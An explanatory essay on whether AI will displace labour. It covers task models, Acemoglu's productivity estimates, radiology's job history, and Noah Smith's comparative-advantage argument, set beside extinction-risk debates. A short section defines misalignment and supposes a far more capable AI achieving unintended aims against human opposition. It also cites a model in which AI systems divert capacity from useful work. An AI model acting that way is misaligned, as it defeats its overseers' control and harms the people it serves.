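# Will AI Displace Labour? Economists' Arguments Compared with Arguments about Extinction Risk

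## What the two debates are about

Two debates about artificial intelligence (AI) have developed in parallel. In one, economists ask what will happen to jobs and wages as AI systems become able to do more of the work people are now paid to do. In the other, computer scientists, philosophers and some economists ask whether AI could kill everybody or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Answering one question does not settle the other, because AI could take away most people's wages without otherwise harming them, or raise wages for twenty years and then cause a catastrophe.

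The debate about work is much older than the one about extinction risk, and it depends on a few terms that economists use more strictly than other people do.

### The economic terms

A task is a unit of work within a job, and most jobs are bundles of tasks. A bank teller, for example, counts cash, checks identities and sells loans. Machines usually take over only some of a job's tasks, so their effect on the job can be hard to predict. The economist Autor (2015) gives the example of the cash machine in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per American branch fell by more than a third. But the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent, because branches had become cheaper to run and deregulation let banks open more of them. The total number of tellers in the country rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though their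 share of the workforce fell.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If a café hires a fifth waiter and takes £90 a day more, after paying for the extra coffee and food, the value of that waiter's marginal product is £90 a day. In a competitive market the wage is also £90 a day, because the café would lose money on the waiter if it paid more, and another café would hire the waiter away if it paid less.

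Average product, the output per worker, differs from marginal product, the output one more worker would add, and much of the pessimists' case rests on the difference. Suppose ten packers in a warehouse pack 1,000 parcels a day, and an eleventh would add another hundred or so. The owner then installs machines that pack 3,000 parcels a day with two people to watch them. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 1,500, but a third watcher would add almost nothing. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that automation tends to widen the gap between average and marginal product, and that no theorem guarantees the two rise together, though economists generally presume they do.

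Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resource. A plumber who spends Saturday painting her own fence gives up the fees she could have earned that day. Comparative advantage, which people often confuse with plain superiority, depends on this idea. A producer has an absolute advantage in something if it can do it better than another producer. It has a comparative advantage if it can do it at a lower opportunity cost, even if it does it worse. David Ricardo, the English economist who made the idea famous, illustrated it in a footnote that appears in the Mises Institute's *Articles of Interest*. Two men can both make shoes and hats, and one of them is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. If the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, the better man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. The better man gives up about 1.1 pairs of shoes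 for every hat he makes, while the weaker man gives up only one pair. The weaker man therefore has the comparative advantage in hats, and both gain if he makes the hats and the better man makes the shoes.

A complement is an input that raises the value of labour, and a substitute is one that replaces labour. The same machine can be both. In Autor's example, an excavator substitutes for a labourer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive one, and complements a labourer who can drive it.

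Labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. If a bakery has £1,000 left after paying for its flour and spends £600 of it on wages, labour's share is 60 per cent. The share can fall while pay rises. If the £1,000 grows to £3,000 and the wage bill for the same staff grows to £900, labour's share halves to 30 per cent, but pay rises by half. How far the share falls depends heavily on whether automation also creates new work for people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40 per cent of income with no new human tasks and about 60 per cent when new tasks balance the automated ones. How far new tasks offset automation is an input to the simulation, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

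### Jobs and pay

Showing that there will be jobs doesn't show that the jobs will pay well, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The usual argument that there will be jobs is about prices. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), the number of jobs roughly matches the number of people who want to work in the long run. If wages are too high for employers to hire everyone, either wages fall or better technology makes the workers worth hiring. But this argument doesn't limit how far wages can fall. The wage at which everyone finds work might be below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can stay alive. Autor, one of the optimists, grants that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

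The number of jobs in a trade can grow while wages fall, as happened with the handloom weavers of northern England. Acemoglu and Johnson put their number at 184,000 in 1806, when a weaver earned about 240 old pence a week. By 1820 there were 240,000 weavers, earning 99 pence a week. Their real wages, meaning what their pay would buy, had more than halved. Some stayed at the loom because they hated factory discipline, but most had no better work to go to because the cotton mills were not yet growing fast enough to employ them.

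The reverse is also possible in theory. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which a person keeps a job for as long as at least one of its core tasks resists automation. As the economy nears full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate. Total labour income can therefore collapse without pay collapsing in the few jobs that remain.

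### Two centuries of machinery

Ricardo was at first optimistic about machines, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that they did not reduce the demand for labour. The recent history of cotton supported this view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Machines had replaced the hand spinners, but so much cheap yarn needed weaving that weavers enjoyed two decades of high pay and many former spinners joined them. Spinning machines complemented the weavers' labour, but the power loom was a substitute for it. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' misery, which Ricardo would have heard about on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, probably changed his mind. They admit that nobody has found the moment when it happened.

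The third edition of Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, from 1821, has a new chapter, "On Machinery", built around a numerical example. An employer has a capital of £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is the food and other necessaries that support his workers for a year. In that year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 of profit. The next year he sets half the men to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before and still takes his £2,000, so he has no reason to hold back. But he now has only £5,500 with which to employ people, instead of £13,000, and the men whom the missing £7,500 supported are out of work. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

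But he did not want to discourage machinery. His example assumed a sudden invention, but he thought real inventions came gradually. Cheaper goods would let employers save more, and in time they would use those savings to hire people again. A country that refused machines would drive its capital abroad.

Wages did eventually rise, but economists dispute how long that took. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that real wages across the British economy were largely flat from the end of the eighteenth century to 1820 and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the story of stagnant wages a misreading of history. Crafts takes a middle position in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, arguing that output per worker grew faster than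 the purchasing power of workers' earnings but that labour's share of income changed little. The answer depends heavily on which wage and price series one trusts. The estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson collect for real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent. Even the highest is slow growth for 63 years, and the weavers fared badly whichever series is used.

After that, the record supports the optimists much more. Autor calculates that an American on the average wage in 2015 could earn in about 17 weeks, after adjusting for inflation, what the average worker in 1915 earned in a year. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. Autor's explanation is that most production needs many different inputs, so when machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that only people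 can do become worth more. Richer customers also buy new things, which creates work for the people who make them. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that the real wages of less educated American workers have fallen significantly since 1980.

John Maynard Keynes gave the fear of machines its modern name, "technological unemployment", in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years people in the advanced countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930, and might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. The fifteen-hour week did not arrive, and Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* judges the forecast "far off the mark".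 Working hours fell, but people used most of the productivity gains to consume more goods and services, which created work for whoever supplied them.

Economists usually reply to people who expect machines to use up the work by accusing them of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. *As Common as Ditchwater* traces the phrase to David Schloss, who mocked "the theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891. The assumption is false because demand for labour derives from demand for what labour makes, which grows with income. When a machine makes shirts cheaper, shirt buyers have money left over, and their spending employs people elsewhere. This reply establishes that the amount of work can grow, but leaves open who, or what, will do the additional work. Nobody had to ask that in 1900, because the new factories could not run without people.

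### What AGI would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human workers in all labour tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses nearly the same definition: AI that can perform every task humans can. In the past, workers displaced by machines could move to tasks that no machine could do, including newly created ones. AGI could do the new tasks too, so even if demand grew without limit, it might not create demand for human workers.

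JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides that draws on Korinek's work, explains the point in terms of scarcity. Before industry, the scarce input was land. In the industrial age it was labour, because people could build more machines but could not manufacture more workers, so each new machine made workers more valuable. If AI makes it possible to manufacture labour, labour stops being the bottleneck and loses its high price. Ricardo anticipated this outcome in a letter to the economist J. R. McCulloch of 30 June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. He wrote that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour, and only the owners of capital would be entitled to consume anything.

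For Korinek and Suh, whether wages would collapse depends on how fast automation proceeds and whether it ever becomes complete; if it is slow enough, wages may rise forever. The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could keep well-paid work even if machines do everything better. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that measures of how "exposed" an occupation is to AI describe what is technically possible and do not predict adoption or job loss.

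### Survival, and three positions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments that AI poses such a risk usually start from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In the argument for extinction, a misaligned system far more capable than people achieves its aims despite their opposition.

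Wages and danger need not move together, even in a single model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an economy in which AI systems may divert part of their capacity from useful work. In that economy, more automation raises output and makes a common loss less likely, but wages may rise or fall. The result assumes that workers stay in tasks that AI cannot perform, so it does not carry over to AGI.

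Most writing on these questions leans towards one of three positions. The first is that work mostly changes as machines take over some tasks and people move to the remaining tasks or to new ones, and that the main problems are the transition and the people who lose from it. Autor's essay states this position well, but he wrote it when he could call the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense "immense". Anyone who holds the position now needs a reason that would still apply if those obstacles were removed.

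According to another view, work mostly loses its value. People may still find paid work, but an extra hour of it adds so little that nobody can live on the wages, and income has to come from owning capital or from the state.

Others argue that human survival matters more than jobs or wages. Governments can tax the owners of machines and support people whose wages have collapsed, even if they start late, but nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. People who hold this view therefore give great weight to even a modest probability of extinction, whatever they expect to happen to jobs.

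## Acemoglu's task model: when machines can do some of the work

Much of the argument about automation now uses a model that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, published with Pascual Restrepo in 2018. The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. It suits an economy in which machines can do only some of the tasks, as was the case in 2018.

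### Three effects on the demand for labour

Employers' spending on labour equals the value they add multiplied by labour's share of it, so a machine can change the demand for labour by changing either number. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) sort the changes into three effects. The displacement effect is the fall in labour's share when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in the remaining tasks when production gets cheaper and output grows. The reinstatement effect is the rise in labour's share when new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage.

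The spreadsheet had all three effects. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, that spreadsheets took over accountants' routine number-crunching in the 1990s and freed them for more complex advisory work. Invented figures show how that could raise or lower the demand for accountants. Suppose an accounting firm adds £100,000 of value a month and pays £80,000 of it in wages. The spreadsheet takes over the arithmetic, and labour's share falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the firm did no more business than before, its wage bill would drop to £60,000, which is the displacement effect. But accounts now cost less to produce, so the firm cuts its prices, and clients who ordered accounts once a year start ordering them every quarter. If value added rises to £120,000,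 the productivity effect brings the wage bill back up to £72,000. Clients then start asking questions that were too expensive to answer by hand, such as what a ten per cent rise in rents would do to profits, and the firm hires people to advise them. If this new task lifts value added to £130,000 and labour's share to 70 per cent, the wage bill reaches £91,000, more than before the spreadsheet.

The model doesn't guarantee that outcome. Without the new task, value added would have had to rise by a third just to keep the wage bill at £80,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always lowers labour's share of value added and may also lower the total demand for labour. The greatest threat to workers is therefore a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it replaces them in their task but saves so little that output hardly grows, and the productivity effect is too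 weak to help them.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to American industries, they found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. They attributed slower employment growth to these changes. So the creation of new tasks, which the optimists rely on, had already weakened before ChatGPT was released.

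### An estimate for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the task framework to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of all inputs combined, over ten years. The estimate relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in TFP equals the share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. Similarly, if a family spends 5 per cent of its income on phone calls and calls become 20 per cent cheaper, the family is better off by 1 per cent of its income.

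The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that each of those two numbers is the product of two others. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could technically help with or take over, account for 20 per cent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of them, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy. In those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27 per cent, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value added, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

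That is the total for ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the first draft, warned readers not to mistake the ten-year figure for an annual one. The draft put the gain at 0.71 per cent, then lowered it to less than 0.55 per cent on the grounds that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context, and an AI system often has no objective measure of success to learn from.

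All these inputs date from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) traces them to their sources. The 20 per cent comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks language models could speed up significantly. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and describes what was profitable at the prices of the time. The 27 per cent is the average result of two experiments with AI assistants, which raised the productivity of customer-service staff by 14 per cent and of analysts by 40 per cent.

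### The same sum with other inputs

If AI affects 30 per cent of the economy and cuts costs there by 30 per cent, the gain is 9 per cent over ten years, or about 0.9 points a year. That is nearly fourteen times Acemoglu's figure, using the same formula. Neither input is outlandish. Aghion and Bunel think that 60 per cent of tasks are exposed and that AI will be profitable in half of them, which makes 30 per cent. The cost saving can be estimated from an experiment in which an AI tool raised programmers' productivity by 56 per cent. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's own labour share gives 30 per cent. Acemoglu left this experiment out because it tested a very narrowly defined task.

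Aghion and Bunel's own estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Their case is strongest on profitability. They object that Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for the share of tasks where AI is profitable depends on AI getting no cheaper in ten years, when the cost of computing had been falling by 22 per cent a year. At that rate, the share would reach about 50 per cent within the decade, or about 80 per cent if costs halved every year. Acemoglu's figure is hard to defend, but raising it to 50 per cent and changing nothing else only increases his estimate from 0.66 to about 1.4 per cent.

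Exposure makes the biggest difference, and Aghion and Bunel have weaker evidence for their figure. Their 60 per cent comes from a study that rated the abilities people use at work, not the tasks they do. It is also not a share of GDP, though they assume that share would be similar. With Acemoglu's 20 per cent and their other three inputs, the gain is 2.3 per cent over ten years. They give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, from Acemoglu's estimate to well above the 30-per-cent calculation.

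They also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of counting tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8. For comparison, they put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5 per cent a year. But this method assumes that AI's effect will be as large as that of electricity or computers, which is the point in dispute.

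More recent estimates differ just as widely. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios, which MIT Stone Center lists beside the earlier estimates. In the modest scenario, TFP rises 0.7 per cent in the six years to 2030. In the extreme one it rises 13.4 per cent, assuming that AI affects half of all tasks, that firms use it in 60 per cent of the cases where they could, and that the cost of each falls by more than half. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used records of how people use Claude to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026), which reports this estimate, finds no error on either side and attributes the gap to a disagreement about what AI does when people use it. Anthropic's figure has the advantage of being based on real use, though people presumably take to a chatbot the tasks where it helps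 most.

Some critics object to the formula as well as the inputs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important channels, mainly research. If AI helps scientists and engineers find new ideas faster, productivity growth could double, and a sum of savings on existing tasks would not include that gain. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate is a lower bound in that respect. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm saves nothing at first if it automates a task as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving. The savings that researchers measure in the first months of an AI tool may therefore be a small part of the eventual total.

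None of these figures is a forecast of jobs. Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because AI affects few tasks, which on its own would reassure workers. But it is also low because AI saves little on each task, so the productivity effect, which raises demand for the remaining work, is weak. In the 30-per-cent version, AI affects more than six times as much of the economy but also raises demand for the remaining work far more.

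### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected firms to automate about 5 per cent of tasks profitably in the near term, and total factor productivity (TFP) to rise by roughly 0.55 per cent over a decade. The TFP estimate is the same as in the April 2024 draft.

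The technology has changed much more. The experiments behind the 27 per cent figure tested assistants that helped a person with a piece of work. Companies now sell agents, which carry out a piece of work themselves in many steps. The MIT Stone Center quotes Acemoglu as saying that marketing them as replacements for people is "a losing proposition". In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he grants that AI's results in programming, software design and the diagnosis of scans are remarkable. But he says, in Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026), that they are confined to laboratory conditions, where the context is clear. This is out of date for programming, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

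His better argument is about the delay between an invention and its use. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 per cent accurate in 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from speech recognition for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. He also points to electricity, which took decades to spread. Aghion and Bunel use electricity to argue the opposite. Its productivity gains came about thirty years after the invention, when factories had rearranged their machines around small electric motors. They count AI's thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which makes the gains due about now. The comparison can't settle much, because the answer depends on the starting date one chooses.

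Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His disagreement with people who expect enormous growth is therefore less about economics than about what AI systems will be able to do, and how soon.

### Radiology: a task and a job

The share of tasks that machines can do doesn't translate directly into a number of lost jobs. The usual example is radiology, because of a prediction the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", since AI would do better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributes the gap between his prediction and what happened to the difference between a task, such as reading a scan, and a job, such as radiology.

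The ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent, by Herpfer's count. A Medscape survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez put their average pay in 2025 at $571,000, up 9 per cent in a year. Another survey, by the doctors' network Doximity and reported by RT Medical, put it at $610,000, up 6.6 per cent. Pay for doctors as a whole rose about 3 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Hospitals also kept training radiologists. They offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, though Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) notes that the share of places filled fell from 98.4 to 97.6 per cent.

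Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. A 2017 model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for medical imaging. Hinton later said that he meant only image analysis, but that is a smaller part of the job than outsiders suppose. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and a larger share overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching.

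Good test results have also misled people about how well the software would work in hospitals. American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

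The size of the productivity effect also depends on demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Doctors got results in about half the time and ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. The productivity effect was large because patients and doctors wanted many more scans than the old system could deliver. Ageing and wider insurance coverage have raised demand since then, so radiologists' recent pay rises don't show that AI has helped them.

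Legal and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Radiology is therefore a weaker guide to other work, because programmers and translators have no such rules to protect them. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of the decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

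Some people in medicine think that the rules are now the main protection for radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that they could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes and disputes his claim. Radiologists who keep their jobs can still lose income. Many breast radiologists are now paid mainly by how much work they do, and one of them, Wendie Berg, warns in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that AI working without a doctor could sharply change their pay.

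### Who gets the new tasks

A job can survive for years on the tasks machines don't do, but in the task model workers' lasting protection comes from new tasks. Acemoglu values these highly, and told Lichtenberg that AI which lets people do things they could not do before is "the real pathway to true human complementarity". With Autor and Johnson he has called for "pro-worker" AI, which they define by whether it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Can AI tools be pro worker*, 2026). One example, from his July essay, is a tool that predicts where a pupil will struggle so that the teacher can help in time. He doubts that companies will build enough of this on their own, and wants governments to tax labour and capital equally and to subsidise demonstration projects.

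Noah Smith complains that Acemoglu assumes many of the new tasks will be harmful. Acemoglu's 2024 paper discusses new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. If Smith is right, Acemoglu is too pessimistic about whether AI will make people better off. But Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent would stand, because it counts only savings on tasks that already exist. The effect on employment would also stand, because people who write manipulative advertisements still have jobs.

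A more serious objection is that machines may also do the new tasks, as AGI could by definition. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that new tasks always raise labour's share because they define them as tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage. In the accounting firm, the questions about rents and profits went to people because no machine could discuss them with a client. If an AI system gives that advice as soon as clients start asking for it, value added still rises to £130,000, but labour's share stays at 60 per cent or falls further. The wage bill is then at most £78,000, less than before the spreadsheet. An optimist can reply that people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines have something more valuable to do.

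## Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage

The best-known version of that reply is a March 2024 blog post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). Smith accepts the pessimists' main premise, that AI may one day do every task better than any person. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024.

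Smith starts from a textbook example. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than his secretary, but every hour he spends typing takes time away from deals, which earn far more. So he pays the secretary to type. This works because there is only one Marc. If he could copy himself for less than the secretary's wage, he would have a copy do the typing instead.

Smith calls this kind of limit a producer-specific constraint, meaning a shortage that limits one producer but not the other. He proposes that AI's constraint is compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on. The world has a limited amount of it at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use it. The owners of compute will therefore put it to its most profitable uses and leave the remaining work to people, even though AI would do that work better.

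### The doctor and the gigaflop

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* illustrates the argument with invented figures. With one gigaflop (a unit of computing power), AI can provide an hour-long medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200 to the patient. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value.

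Smith says only that anything else the doctor did with her hour would be worth much less than $200. If she could produce $50 as an engineer, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| The gigaflop does | The doctor does | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Engineering | $1,050 |
| Engineering | Nothing | $2,000 |
| Engineering | Medicine | $2,200 |

Output is highest when the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better than she is at medicine and forty times better at engineering. Employing her adds $200 to what the gigaflop can produce alone, so an employer gains by hiring her at any wage below $200.

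Smith also argues that the wage could be high. If AI made the economy grow by 10 or 20 per cent a year, income per head might eventually reach $10 million in 2024 dollars. A rich customer would then hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

### How much the doctor can earn

The table shows that the doctor should work, but not what she will be paid. Smith doesn't spell out that the example also limits her pay. A patient can buy treatment from her or from an AI system, and an hour of the gigaflop does as much good as five of her hours, so nobody will pay more for her hour than a fifth of what an hour of the gigaflop costs.

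When a gigaflop of compute costs $2,000, the limit on the doctor's pay is $400, which has no effect because her hour is worth only $200 to the patient. Once the gigaflop costs less than $1,000, the limit falls below $200 and starts to hold down her pay. She can earn at most $100 when it costs $500 and at most $10 when it costs $50, even though she is as good a doctor as before and keeps her comparative advantage in medicine at all these prices. The limit also applies to Smith's rich society, where the gigaflop would have to cost at least $10,000 before anyone would pay a person $2,000 for an appointment.

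The economist Josh Hendrickson has since restated the argument in a form that covers any task. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, writes *w* for the wage and *c* for the price of a unit of compute. *L(j)* is the amount of task *j* that a worker gets done, and *A(j)* is the amount that a unit of compute gets done. People should do the task whenever

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*

which means whenever a unit of output costs less to buy from a person than from a machine. Multiplying both sides by *L(j)* gives

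*w < c × L(j) / A(j)*

and this is the doctor's wage limit again, with *L(j)/A(j)* equal to one fifth. Each task has its own ratio, so people do best to move to the task in which AI is least far ahead of them. There is always such a task, and some wage at which it pays to hire a person for it. But the wage is tied to the price of compute.

In a post meant to reassure, Hendrickson argues that as AI improves, demand for compute rises and demand for labour falls. Jobs survive because wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice in some tasks. Running more AI agents doesn't change this, because they also need compute and bid up its price. Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage would be little comfort if wages fell so far that people could barely live on them. But he argues that firms can invest either in automation or in new tasks that use a lot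 of labour, and that cheap labour makes the new tasks more attractive. This adds a price mechanism to Acemoglu's hope about new tasks, but it has the same weakness, because the wage limit also applies to the new tasks if AI can do them.

Many people have a comparative advantage and still have very little to live on. Everybody in Africa has a comparative advantage in something, but about a fifth of the continent's people are undernourished.

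### Will compute stay expensive?

Readers of Smith's post soon objected that compute would become far cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith replied in an update that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of whatever AI is best at producing. This raises the value of AI's best uses, and therefore the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. On this view, that opportunity cost keeps rising "without limit", however cheap the hardware gets.

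Smith is right that the opportunity cost of compute can't reach zero while anyone still has to choose between uses. But the doctor's pay depends on how high that cost is, and the price of anything firms can keep producing tends towards the cost of producing it. If a gigaflop costs $50 to supply and sells for $2,000, competitors will build more until most of the $1,950 profit has gone. Extra demand then leads to more chips, and it keeps the price up only if something stops firms from building them. Some engineering work may still be worth $2,000 a gigaflop, or $20,000. But once compute is plentiful, its owners will already have enough for that work, and the opportunity cost of the next gigaflop will be the value of the best remaining use.

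This has already happened with arithmetic. People once earned a living doing calculations by hand. Modern processors can be used for far more valuable work than multiplying two numbers for a shopkeeper, yet no shopkeeper hires a person to free up a processor, because another processor is cheaper than the person.

Smith also makes an argument about supply. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much while factory costs have risen, so he infers that the rise comes from bottlenecks peculiar to chip-making. If so, compute would stay scarce even if its makers could buy all the energy they wanted. But the price of compute depends on a factory's output as well as its cost. A factory that costs twice as much but produces four times the computing power halves the cost of compute. Aghion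 and Bunel report that the cost of computing has fallen by 22 per cent a year, which suggests that output has grown much faster than the cost of the factories.

However, cheaper compute need not make the doctor poor. If the price of a gigaflop falls to $50, an AI appointment also costs $50, and her $10 buys a fifth of one. At the limit, an hour of her work always buys a fifth of a gigaflop, whatever the gigaflop costs, and the same holds for anything produced with compute alone. But she may struggle to afford goods that need other inputs. Suppose a week's food costs $100. At $200 an hour she earns that in half an hour, but at $10 an hour she has to work for ten hours. AI may make food cheaper too, by improving seeds and running the farms, but food also takes land and energy, and firms cannot manufacture more land. As a commenter on one of the 2026 essays discussed below pointed out, wages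 and the prices of what people want may both fall, and what matters is which falls faster.

### Land, energy and capital

Hendrickson's illustration is more encouraging than the doctor's case. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Adam gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, while Betty gives up only two, so Betty should grow the bananas. Then Adam finds a technique that makes him ten times as productive at both, so he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He still gives up four carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

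Betty benefits from this trade. If Adam wants more than her five bananas, he has to grow the others himself, so the price of a banana settles at the four carrots he gives up to grow one. Betty's crop therefore buys 20 carrots, twice what she could grow herself. But the example assumes that Betty has land to farm. Suppose she rents her field, and Adam has time to farm it as well as his own. He could grow 80 carrots on it, so he could offer the landlord far more rent than the 20 carrots her whole crop is worth. Betty would then lose the field, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in bananas.

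Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people when the shortage is specific to AI, but people and AI both need energy. If turning energy into compute were easy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. He gives two partial precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, and households nearby sometimes go short. In India in the late nineteenth century, the spread of cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. Smith doubts that governments would let AI cause such shortages on a larger scale, and expects them to limit its use of resources or tax its owners.

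In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024), Steve Newman, a software engineer who blogs about AI, says this passage shows Smith moving from an economic argument, that people will have work, to a political one, that society wouldn't let everyone starve. Newman hopes the political claim is true but says it is a very different argument.

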